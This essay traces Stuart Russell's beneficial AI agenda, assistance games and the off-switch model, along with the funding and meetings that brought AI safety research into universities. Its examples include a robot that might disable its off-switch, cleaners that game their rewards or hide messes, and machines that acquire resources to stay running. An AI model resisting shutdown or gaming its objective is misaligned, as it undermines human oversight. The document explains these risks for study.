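# Beneficial AI and the Acceptance of Safety Research in Academic Computer Science

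## Russell's proposal and the state of academic AI around 2014

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or loss of control. Until the mid-2010s, most people who wrote about losing control of AI worked outside computer science departments, and most computer scientists did not think the problem was theirs. Since then, universities have begun to teach the subject, the large AI conferences have published papers on it, and the field gained a professional association in 2024. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for this change from inside the discipline. From about 2014 he held that researchers should build machines that pursue human objectives while uncertain what those objectives are, which is the beneficial AI agenda. How much this agenda contributed to the later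 change is disputed.

### Stuart Russell

Russell took a physics degree at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, and has been at Berkeley ever since, according to his World Economic Forum profile. His early research concerned rational decision-making, and in particular the impossibility of perfect rationality. He explained in an April 2015 interview in Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, that a perfectly rational agent would have to optimise over the entire future, which no computer can do. So he came to safety from the theory of rational agents, and he later disagreed with his colleagues about an assumption in that theory.

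Russell's honours included the 1995 Computers and Thought Award, which goes to younger AI researchers, but his textbook probably mattered more to his standing in the field. He and Peter Norvig, later director of research at Google, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, and it became the standard introduction to AI. According to the author's note in Russell's book *Human Compatible*, over 1,300 universities use it. By 2014, many of the people who reviewed conference papers and sat on hiring committees must have learned what AI was from this textbook. They could hardly dismiss Russell as an outsider when he told them that the definition was wrong.

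AI researchers could still ignore Russell. The first edition of his textbook already had a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, which he told Quanta he wrote because people in the field "weren't really thinking about that very much". An August 2026 profile in Air Mail says he has been warning about AI since the 1990s, with hardly anyone listening. He had the prize and the textbook for most of that time, so his standing alone cannot have been enough to make the field listen.

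### The standard model and the assistance game

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual way of designing AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives examples ranging from route planners, which find the shortest path to a goal, to reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way.

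The weak point is the objective. Suppose a designer tells a household robot to put a full cup of coffee on the table by seven. That objective leaves out the price of the beans, the noise, and the cat asleep on the counter. A robot with limited abilities will do little damage, but a very capable one can consider far more plans, and its objective doesn't penalize those that harm the cat.

Russell stated the general point in a 2014 passage that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces. If a machine optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. People who care about one of those variables may hate the result. The coffee robot does exactly as told but lacks value alignment, which is agreement between the objective a machine pursues and what people actually want.

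One remedy is to have the machine work out the objective for itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine is given a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by having the machine observe behaviour and look for the goals that would explain it. Russell described the idea in a 1998 conference paper and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000. The technique was therefore well over a decade old when he put it at the centre of an argument about safety. In an answer on the website Edge in 2015, he imagined a robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances.

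In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper Russell co-wrote, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two flaws in the simple version of the proposal, in which a robot learns only by watching. First, a robot that copies its owner's goals will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of satisfying its owner. The deeper flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person performs the task as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there, which is a poor way to teach. It would be more sensible for the owner to stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what happens to a pot left on the heating plate, and for the robot to ask about the button with the steam symbol.

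Their solution was the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to what the human might want and revises them as the two interact. Both earn more of the shared reward if the human teaches and the robot learns, so neither has to be instructed to do so. The paper includes a proof that the kind of expert demonstration inverse reinforcement learning assumes is in general not the human's best move in such a game. Later work on the same model found that an uncertain robot can have a reason to let a person switch it off.

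Assistance games break only partly with the standard model, because the robot still maximises something. Russell concedes that if the robot could never learn more about its owner, it could average over its guesses and treat the result as a fixed objective. The difference is that evidence about preferences keeps arriving while the machine runs. That evidence is hard to interpret because people often act against their own interests. A machine that took every human move as deliberate would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. The 2016 model also included only one human, whose preferences never changed.

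### Long-term risk before 2014

Respected researchers had worried for decades about losing control of intelligent machines. Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about putting the wrong purpose into a machine that nobody could interrupt. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smart enough to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

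By the 2000s, most people working full time on these questions were not computer scientists with university posts. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues took up Good's argument in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. These authors published in their own institutes' reports, in edited volumes and in books. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became the best known of the books.

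In May 2014 Russell, Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek complained in a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, that little serious research on the subject went on outside non-profit institutes. They named four, which were the two above, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. They were not neutral observers, since Tegmark had just helped to found the Future of Life Institute and Russell was an adviser to CSER by December. But there is good independent evidence of how the mainstream felt.

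The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society in the United States, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 names, many of them among the best known in the field. The list includes Andrew Ng but not Russell. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control, partly because progress had been steady and AI scientists themselves found its pace "somewhat disappointing". The alarm seemed to come from novelists, film-makers and futurists. The subgroup on these concerns suggested reaching out to the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", so that attention could return to nearer-term problems.

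The panel's members agreed that more work on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. They would apparently have welcomed a good deal of technical work now considered AI safety, as long as they did not have to accept the prediction of catastrophe that was supposed to motivate it.

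About five years later Bart Selman, one of the co-chairs, described a change of mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk. He recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist, but said a good fraction of AI researchers now felt differently. His main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. After more than fifty years, systems were starting to see and hear. The slides present Russell as the source of a promising design approach, not as a reason for the change. This is only one person's account, but Selman was well placed to observe the change, and he dates it to before most of Russell's campaign.

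Many sceptics remained. In November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued against the whole discussion in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), calling fear of AI a kind of religion that had become attached to useful engineering. He asked readers to imagine cheap assassination drones, controlled in one case by terrorists and in the other by an algorithm. He argued that the danger is the same in both cases, so society should deal with the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm, which he considered speculative. He also blamed the mythology around AI for the periodic "AI winters", when inflated promises led to disappointment and funding collapsed.

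### "An intrinsic part of the field"

Russell was among those who replied to Lanier on Edge. He wrote that his concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". This greatly weakens the charge of religion, since a machine need not be a creature of any kind to pursue a badly chosen objective well. It is a weaker answer to Lanier's complaint that no existing algorithm was good enough to be dangerous. Russell answered that complaint with an example from history. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But a single case chosen for its ending doesn't show how often confident experts turn out to be right.

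According to the account of the reply in CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), Russell opposed regulating basic research. He wanted the field to change its own goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and to treat alignment as fusion researchers treat containment. In his lecture slides from around January 2015, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he used the same comparison to answer the charge of Luddism. He wrote that solving the problem should be "an intrinsic part of the field" and added, "It isn't “Ethics of AI”, it's common sense!"

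The comparison with fusion implies that AI researchers should work on alignment themselves. Fusion researchers do not leave containment to ethicists, because a reactor that cannot hold its plasma is a failed reactor. If alignment is like containment, it belongs in standard AI textbooks and conferences, and an AI researcher who ignores it is doing AI badly. In his 2015 Edge answer, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", and asked why the field never held an AI system responsible for having the wrong objective.

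The analogy is weak in one respect: a fusion researcher has to care about containment because an experiment that loses it stops working, while a misaligned AI system may still work well enough to sell. Russell himself had described the commercial pressure to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014) in February of that year, saying that companies could gain billions from marginal improvements. In the Quanta interview, he argued that failures would also hurt sales, since nobody would buy domestic robots after one or two had put the cat in the oven for dinner. That is plausible for failures this obvious, but less so for harms that are slow or hard to trace to a product.

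Russell also admitted that "provably aligned" was "a deliberately provocative statement", since it joined mathematical proof to something as vague as human values. The programme was also unfinished. A magazine profile, *AI and Uncertainty*, traces the central idea to a winter evening in 2014, when Russell was taking the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal. Yet in the Edge answer, uncertainty about human values came last among five reasons for optimism, and the slides give cooperative inverse reinforcement learning a couple of lines. In 2014 and early 2015 Russell was offering his colleagues a diagnosis of the problem and a list of possible research directions, and the formal model followed in 2016.

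In the abstract of a 2015 lecture, posted by Krakovna (2015) in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, Russell acknowledged that some in the mainstream dismissed concerns about AI, and he called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". Slides from the Future of Life Institute (2017) show that he was still collecting objections two years later, including the remark that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that humanity was in effect spending billions on moving to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

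### Academic acceptance, and what might have caused it

Whether the field did reorient itself depends on what counts as acceptance. A subject can be fashionable at conference dinners and have no place in a department. Academic acceptance here means a subject's presence in five places:

- teaching, meaning courses and the textbooks they rely on;
- the main track of the large conferences, which is the fully reviewed programme, as opposed to workshops, which are smaller and easier to enter;
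- faculty posts for people who work chiefly on the subject;
- public research funding, as distinct from gifts by private donors;
- professional bodies, whether an old society takes the subject up or its researchers found a new one.

These commitments range from a workshop that lasts a day to a permanent post that can bind a department for thirty years. In 2014 there were only faint signs that the field accepted safety research. The leading textbook had a section on the subject, and in 2013 Russell had put the question to a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, with funding from the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, as he noted in *The Future of AI*. But the panel was only a discussion, and the AAAI's own study had ended in polite disbelief.

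All five signs have become stronger since then, some much more than others. Russell called for this change before it happened, but that does not make him the cause. Whether he was depends on what would have happened to safety research in universities if he had stuck to probability theory. People have given four answers. The first is that Russell's standing was a main cause, because a senior professor and textbook author made it respectable for others to work on a subject that had looked like science fiction. The second credits funders and outside organisations, which paid for the research, trained the newcomers and would have found another professor to back. The third is that language models caused the change by putting capable and visibly flawed systems in front of every computer scientist, regardless of what anyone had argued in 2014. The fourth is that universities accepted a narrower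 or different kind of safety, closer to the verification work the AAAI panel already liked than to the reorientation Russell asked for, so the change to be explained is not the one he proposed.

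## The view that Russell's standing was a main cause

In 2014, a doctoral student who wanted to study loss of control over AI needed a supervisor who would take her on, and a few years later she would need a hiring committee that did not hold the topic against her. People who credit Russell with the field's change of mind think he did much to make both easier to find, and they can explain fairly specifically how.

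### The insider argument

The first argument for this view is that Russell made safety research respectable. Researchers cannot check every claim from outside their own specialism, so they partly go by who is speaking. A busy computer scientist could assume that philosophers and non-profit institutes did not know how the systems worked, but could hardly assume that of Russell. Junior researchers who were privately worried could now point to him when a colleague laughed. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, makes nearly the same argument in *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, which recommends Russell's Berkeley research centre to donors. The adviser argues that because safety is a controversial subject, the centre's ability to give it academic legitimacy "is likely to be especially valuable".

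But respectability alone did not give students research problems to work on. The next step was to restate the worry in mathematics the field already used. Answering "Will machines escape our control?" requires a forecast, and AI conferences have no good way of reviewing forecasts of that kind. Russell and his students turned part of the worry into a problem of decision-making under uncertainty, which AI researchers had studied for decades.

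Their treatment of the off-switch is a good example. People often propose a switch as the answer to a dangerous robot, and the usual reply is that a clever robot would disable it. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, describes the Berkeley group's model, in which a robot either carries out a plan or announces it first, so that a person can switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the robot announces the plan, and the person knows which case she is in, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. The robot therefore does better by announcing the plan and leaving the switch alone.

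In general, if *U* is the plan's unknown value to the person, waiting for her decision is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's guesses. This is never less than E[*U*], the value of going ahead, or zero, the value of switching off. The advantage disappears once the robot is sure whether the plan is good, and it can reverse if the person often makes mistakes. Founders Pledge therefore overstated the result when it credited the group with a proof that its systems are "necessarily deferential to humans".

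A referee who thinks robot takeovers are nonsense can still check that inequality. She can also object that real people make mistakes, and ask for an experiment. Once the subject has problems like this, students can write theses on them, and departments can judge the theses, and later the job candidates, without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

The argument depends on both Russell's standing and formal work, because neither had been enough alone. Russell's standing had not won acceptance for safety research before 2014, and few computer science departments took notice of the formal papers by MIRI's researchers. On this view, 2016 was different because someone the field already trusted was offering it problems it already knew how to evaluate.

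### Berkeley before the centre

The earliest evidence is a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI", which Russell's project ran in spring 2016. Kumar reports that about 20 doctoral students from several disciplines and five undergraduates took part, and that weekly group meetings on the subject followed. This was a respectable turnout for a topic many computer scientists still thought silly. There were hardly any jobs in safety at the time, so the students presumably came out of interest in the subject or in Russell. But they were students at Russell's own university, so the course is weak evidence about students elsewhere.

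Russell also tried to interest other scientists in the problem. With Selman and two other co-chairs, he helped design two workshops with the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. Twenty-five people attended the first, in April 2016. The invitation list for the second, that autumn, included scientists who had never considered the problem, and the organisers hoped they would adopt it as a serious research agenda. Kumar wrote about the second workshop a month before it took place, so we can't tell from that account whether they did.

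Kumar lists 19 talks and panels that Russell took part in between November 2015 and June 2016. He spoke at Davos, at CERN and to American intelligence officials, but only two or three of the events were obviously gatherings of AI or robotics researchers. Talks like these can make a subject famous, but it is harder to see how a panel at Davos would change a machine learning referee's mind.

By the end of 2017 there was better evidence from the conferences. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, noted that NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences, had accepted the Berkeley group's *Inverse Reward Design* as an oral presentation. He knew of no safety paper that mainstream academics had received better. *Inverse Reward Design* describes a robot that treats the reward its designer wrote as a clue to what the designer meant, which is clearly part of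 the beneficial AI agenda. But a referee could admire the paper as a clever way of specifying rewards without sharing Russell's reason for wanting one, so its reception is weak evidence that sceptics had come to share his worry.

### The founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The founding grant was $5,555,550 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, which also lists seven other investigators and collaborators. The computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. Selman's involvement was particularly useful because he had co-chaired the AAAI panel that politely dismissed the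 radical scenarios seven years earlier.

Open Philanthropy expected the centre to make it much easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps build a career on it, and thought that people already in the field might get more time for the work. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. This reasoning, which the funder set out in advance, is close to the insider argument. Russell had similar plans. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, quotes him as hoping to find doctoral students and postdocs and "to start training the researchers who will take this forward".

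The funder wrote that Russell appeared to be more focused on these risks "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware", and that he had a good reputation throughout the field. This supports the view that his standing mattered, because it suggests that nobody could easily have taken his place.

The same grant page also supports the view that the money mattered. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. He had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this was already allocated. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide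 much soon. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but those grants are very competitive, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision.

If all this is accurate, the centre needed both Russell and the grant, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them. The funder chose him because he already had standing, then paid for a centre that gave him more. It also helped promote his book. Good Ventures' *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible* records $17,000 for a publicity firm in January 2020, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The sum is trivial and the press had been covering *Human Compatible* since October, but the payment shows how hard it is to find any part of Russell's later influence that his funders did not contribute to.

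The August 2016 grant cannot explain how the argument or the mathematics began, because Russell was making his case in public by 2014, and both the course and the first version of the assistance game paper came before the grant. But other funding was already available. The paper is among the publications from Russell's Future of Life Institute grant, which was part of a programme that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded. Russell also sat on the institute's scientific advisory board.

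Russell may also have influenced the funder. Open Philanthropy interviewed him in February 2014, two years before it made AI risk a major priority, and discussed a grant with him several times. The subject had a reputation for science fiction, so the foundation was probably reassured that the textbook's author took it seriously, though this is a guess. If it is right, Russell also deserves credit for part of what the money later achieved.

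### The 50% forecast

Open Philanthropy attached a forecast to the grant, giving a 50% chance that after two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have what at least one of the funder's technical advisers considered a reasonably good reputation in the field. The launch grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, so some of the doubt may have been about money alone. Still, the funder evidently did not think that Russell's standing guaranteed success, even though he was the best-placed academic it knew of.

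Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the result. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explains that the person who made a forecast typically scores it, usually when the grant comes up for renewal. This grant came up for renewal by January 2021, so someone should have scored the forecast around then. The renewal notice doesn't mention it, and Prieto gives only overall figures. By March 2022, staff had marked 743 forecasts true or false, out of 1,345 that were ready for scoring.

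The prediction probably came true. An estimate based on the centre's financial records puts its 2019 budget at around $3 million, and Dewey's remarks at the end of 2017 suggest that it had also met the condition about reputation. But Dewey worked for the funder and was recommending the centre to donors at the time. Meeting these conditions would also be a poor test of the insider argument, which is about the opinions of referees and hiring committees, not those of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

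### Later funding, and the centre in 2026

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, renewed its support in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The five-year grant, which now stands at $11,955,246, is more than twice the first. Open Philanthropy intended it to expand research and student training.

Smaller grants went to particular needs, many of them through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that works with the centre. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* records a $250,000 grant for hiring engineers in January 2019, after professors and students said that more engineering help would speed up their research. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,126,160, mainly for a computing cluster. The Initiative also supported the centre's interns,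 at first with $500,000 from Open Philanthropy over two years. That grant had grown to $1,050,000 by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $17.1 million, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy thus gave about 95% of the money in the available totals, and all three are private donors with an existing interest in catastrophic risk. If Russell's name had made the subject respectable by then, one might expect ordinary research funders to have provided more of the money. However, a professor with one generous donor may also have less reason to apply for government grants.

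The money did build up CHAI. Around the time of the renewal, Founders Pledge counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, roughly 25 doctoral students and a staff of five, and some former members already had posts at other leading universities. The annual workshop has also grown, from 85 people in 2019 to about 250 invitations in 2026. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) gives the location as Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had also met.

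The call for posters for that workshop listed 15 topics. Three of them, provably beneficial AI, value alignment and assistance games, are recognisably Russell's original programme, and a few others, such as bounded rationality, are older interests of his. The rest range from guardrails for language models to AI ethics and governance. Organisers write such lists to attract as many people as possible, so the proportions mean little. They also don't weaken the insider argument, which requires that Russell made the subject respectable, not that everyone adopted his method. But they do make it harder to use the workshop's size as a measure of support for assistance games.

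### Testimony about Russell's influence

The best evidence would be researchers' own accounts of why they took up safety and whether they would have done so without Russell. Dewey's evidence from 2017 was less direct. People at the centre had reported that many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI were naming safety as a possible research focus. This is what we would expect if the insider argument were right. But Dewey gave no count, and applicants tend to shape their statements to suit the professors they hope will supervise them. Some may have picked up the worry from Bostrom's book and then applied to Berkeley because Russell was there. Russell would have affected where those students did their research more than what it was about.

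Andrew Critch's career fits that second pattern. Critch was on leave from MIRI when he helped to launch the centre, and in March 2018 he accepted a position as its first research scientist, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. He was already in the field, and the centre gave him a place to work in academia. A large part of what Russell's standing achieved in the early years may have been to let people whom others had persuaded do the work inside a university, where they would meet students who had not heard of MIRI.

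Selman's testimony counts against Russell as the cause of the change in mood. Selman had collaborated with him from the start and had every reason to credit him, yet he said his colleagues had begun to take the warnings seriously because machines could now see and hear. But Selman was describing the period before the centre existed. Russell could have had little to do with that change in mood and still have done a good deal to make theses and jobs in safety research possible.

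Founders Pledge also recommended the centre, but its endorsement adds less than it seems to because it rests largely on Open Philanthropy's opinion. Founders Pledge repeated the judgement that no comparably senior researcher was as focused on these risks, citing Open Philanthropy's grant page. For evidence that the centre was helping the field to grow, it relied on Dewey, and said that it was deferring to him as an expert. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it unrelated grants.

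All this is good evidence that Russell mattered at Berkeley, where he had students and a mathematical model before he had a centre. The evidence that he changed minds in other departments is much weaker. A sceptical professor at another university who let a student work on safety in 2018 might have done so because of Russell, the student's outside funding, or what neural networks had started to do.

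Russell's vocabulary certainly spread. He has said that he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an interview he gave to The Information. He complained that people take the goal to be a machine that is perfectly aligned with humans and knows exactly what they want, which he thinks is unattainable. In 2014 he had barely begun to develop his idea that the machine should be uncertain about what humans want, so researchers who adopted the term early could easily have missed that idea.

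## The view that funders and outside organisations were the main cause

Others helped Russell find an audience for his vocabulary. Bostrom wrote the bestseller *Superintelligence*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for the meeting that led to an open letter from AI researchers, and Elon Musk provided most of the money for the first grants. People who give this network the main credit regard Russell as its best route into computer science departments. They argue that if he had refused, the network would still have had its concerns and its money, and someone would have approached another professor.

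The timing helps their case. By July 2015 the network had published its book, held its meeting, released its letter and chosen 37 research teams to fund. Russell's centre opened more than a year later.

### Bostrom's book

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, regardless of the effect on people. He considered ways to control such a machine, including confining it, limiting its ambitions and having it learn what people value, and found problems with each.

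The book's effect on donors is easier to see than its effect on professors. In July 2015 Bostrom's institute and CSER won a £1 million grant, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) presents the institute's growth as following the book, which Musk and Bill Gates had both endorsed. A university press office has good reason to credit a bestseller by one of the university's own staff, but the book plausibly helped to attract Musk as a donor, and his money certainly paid for grants.

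Bostrom's book cannot have first prompted Russell's concern, since he had already raised the question in public before it came out. A machine learning student could also finish the book alarmed but with no experiment to run.

### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute brought the worried outsiders and the AI establishment together in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, CSER and the institute supported the meeting. Journalists were kept out, and participants could not share each other's remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, including Russell and his co-author Norvig, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Horvitz and Selman, who had reported the AAAI panel's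 scepticism in 2009, were also members.

The organisers gave only part of the programme to the risk of catastrophe. The first morning was an overview, with one talk each on law, economics, the path to human-level AI and, from Russell, the long-term future of AI. The afternoon session covered jobs and economic growth, and the next morning's covered how and when anyone might build human-level AI. The session on the intelligence explosion was not until the second afternoon, when Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke and Yudkowsky joined the panel afterwards. Both days also had about two hours for discussion or time on the beach. A professor who would never have gone to a MIRI workshop could come for the economics and also hear the talks on catastrophe.

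The organisers seem to have cared more about participants' standing in AI than about their experience with safety. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale who attended, noticed how few people came from machine ethics, engineering ethics or the study of accidents in complex systems, as Wallach, Gomes and colleagues recount in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*. Some of these fields had worked on machine safety for years, and Wallach concluded that the organisers either knew little about them or did not consider their work a priority. If the aim was to change what AI researchers thought respectable, inviting the presidents of their societies probably made more sense.

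The open letter followed within days and called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Its early signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and by the end of the year it had nearly 7,000 signatures. Musk then promised $10 million. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) credits the meeting with helping to launch everything the institute achieved that year. Annual reports tend to make such claims, but Open Philanthropy, an outside organisation considering a contribution, was also impressed by how quickly the institute had organised the meeting and by the meeting's decisive result.

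### What the researchers signed

The substance was in a research agenda that people at the meeting helped to draft. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published it in the AAAI's magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Tegmark was the institute's president, and Daniel Dewey helped to run its grant competition before he moved to Open Philanthropy. Only Russell held a chair in computer science.

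The short-term half of the agenda covers research on unemployment and inequality, on legal and ethical questions such as who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, and on making software reliable. The long-term half covers research on systems that could outdo people at most cognitive tasks. The computer science parts of both halves have the same four headings.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
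|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys stated constraints | Proving anything about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Writing requirements that do not permit unwanted behaviour | Giving a powerful system values that nobody can write out in full |
| Security | Can an outsider manipulate it? | Detecting intrusions and malicious code | Containing an AI system that may itself be the attacker |
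| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing a car back to its driver | Designing systems that do not resist shutdown |

This layout makes the long-term worries look like harder versions of problems that computer scientists already accepted. Under validity, the example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Any programmer will recognise this as a badly written requirement. The long-term half covers what happens when a system with such a requirement is powerful and works without supervision. A reader who accepts the vacuum cleaner example has no obvious point at which to dismiss the rest as science fiction.

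The step from the short-term half to the long-term half is less smooth in places. Engineers had already proved an entire operating system kernel correct against its specification, the kind of success that makes verification respectable. But because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable. A machine checking its own successor would run into this difficulty. Russell and colleagues took the problem from researchers at MIRI, who had written about it, and cited Bostrom's book six times, always in the long-term half. Outsiders therefore supplied many of the concerns, which were arranged under headings from the academic discipline.

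Signing the agenda committed researchers to very little. Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible chance of AI surpassing people was enough to justify some research, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also described their work as a natural continuation of the AAAI panel's. A researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could sign in support of verification research and carry on with their own work in that field. The 7,000 signatures therefore show that supporting the subject publicly had become safe, but not how many signatories accepted the long-term half of the agenda.

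They are even weaker evidence of support for the beneficial AI agenda. The paper mentions inverse reinforcement learning only as something that "may offer a viable approach" to one of dozens of problems, and it does not list uncertainty about human objectives among its priorities. The document that the field signed, and to which Russell had lent his name, was much broader than his own programme.

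### The first grants

Of Musk's $10 million, $6 million was for a first round of research grants. About 300 people and groups applied. Open Philanthropy helped review the proposals, decided that some good ones would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million for 37 teams, though its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now puts the total at $6.5 million.

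More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Russell and a MIRI researcher also received grants, but so did Rossi, the AAAI's current president Tom Dietterich, and its past president Manuela Veloso. Dietterich proposed algorithms that would detect situations their designers had not foreseen, and would then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Veloso wanted robots to explain their decisions. Another grantee, Owain Evans, planned to infer people's preferences from their behaviour even when they procrastinate or plan badly, which inverse reinforcement learning is known to handle poorly.

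Within six months of the meeting, three current or former heads of major AI organisations had accepted money from a programme whose stated purpose was to keep AI safe. This is the best evidence that the network did not depend on Russell. He may have helped to persuade the three, but by then an AI professor who wanted a respectable precedent could cite several.

The individual grants were small. Many projects received about $60,000 a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. The money did more to get professors' attention than to pay for their labour. Eighteen months in, the institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, and its grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops.

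Open Philanthropy thought the programme had made safety research seem more legitimate, but would not say by how much. Dewey thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. Eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with one's money and career, who might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that academics would relabel their existing research as safety work without changing it. Dewey had helped to run the programme he was judging, so these admissions make the assessment more believable.

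Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was also under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because reviewers had favoured proposals under $100,000 and some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn between rounds. Deep learning was already taking over the field, so the first safety grants partly missed the researchers who would soon matter most.

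### The route through company researchers

Those researchers got their own agenda in June 2016, with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. Four of the six worked at Google or OpenAI, and the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. The paper covers accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine learning systems, and illustrates five problems with an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it is slower, cover up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. The other two problems are how to supervise the robot when people have time to check only a little of its work, and how to keep it reliable in a building unlike the one it trained in.

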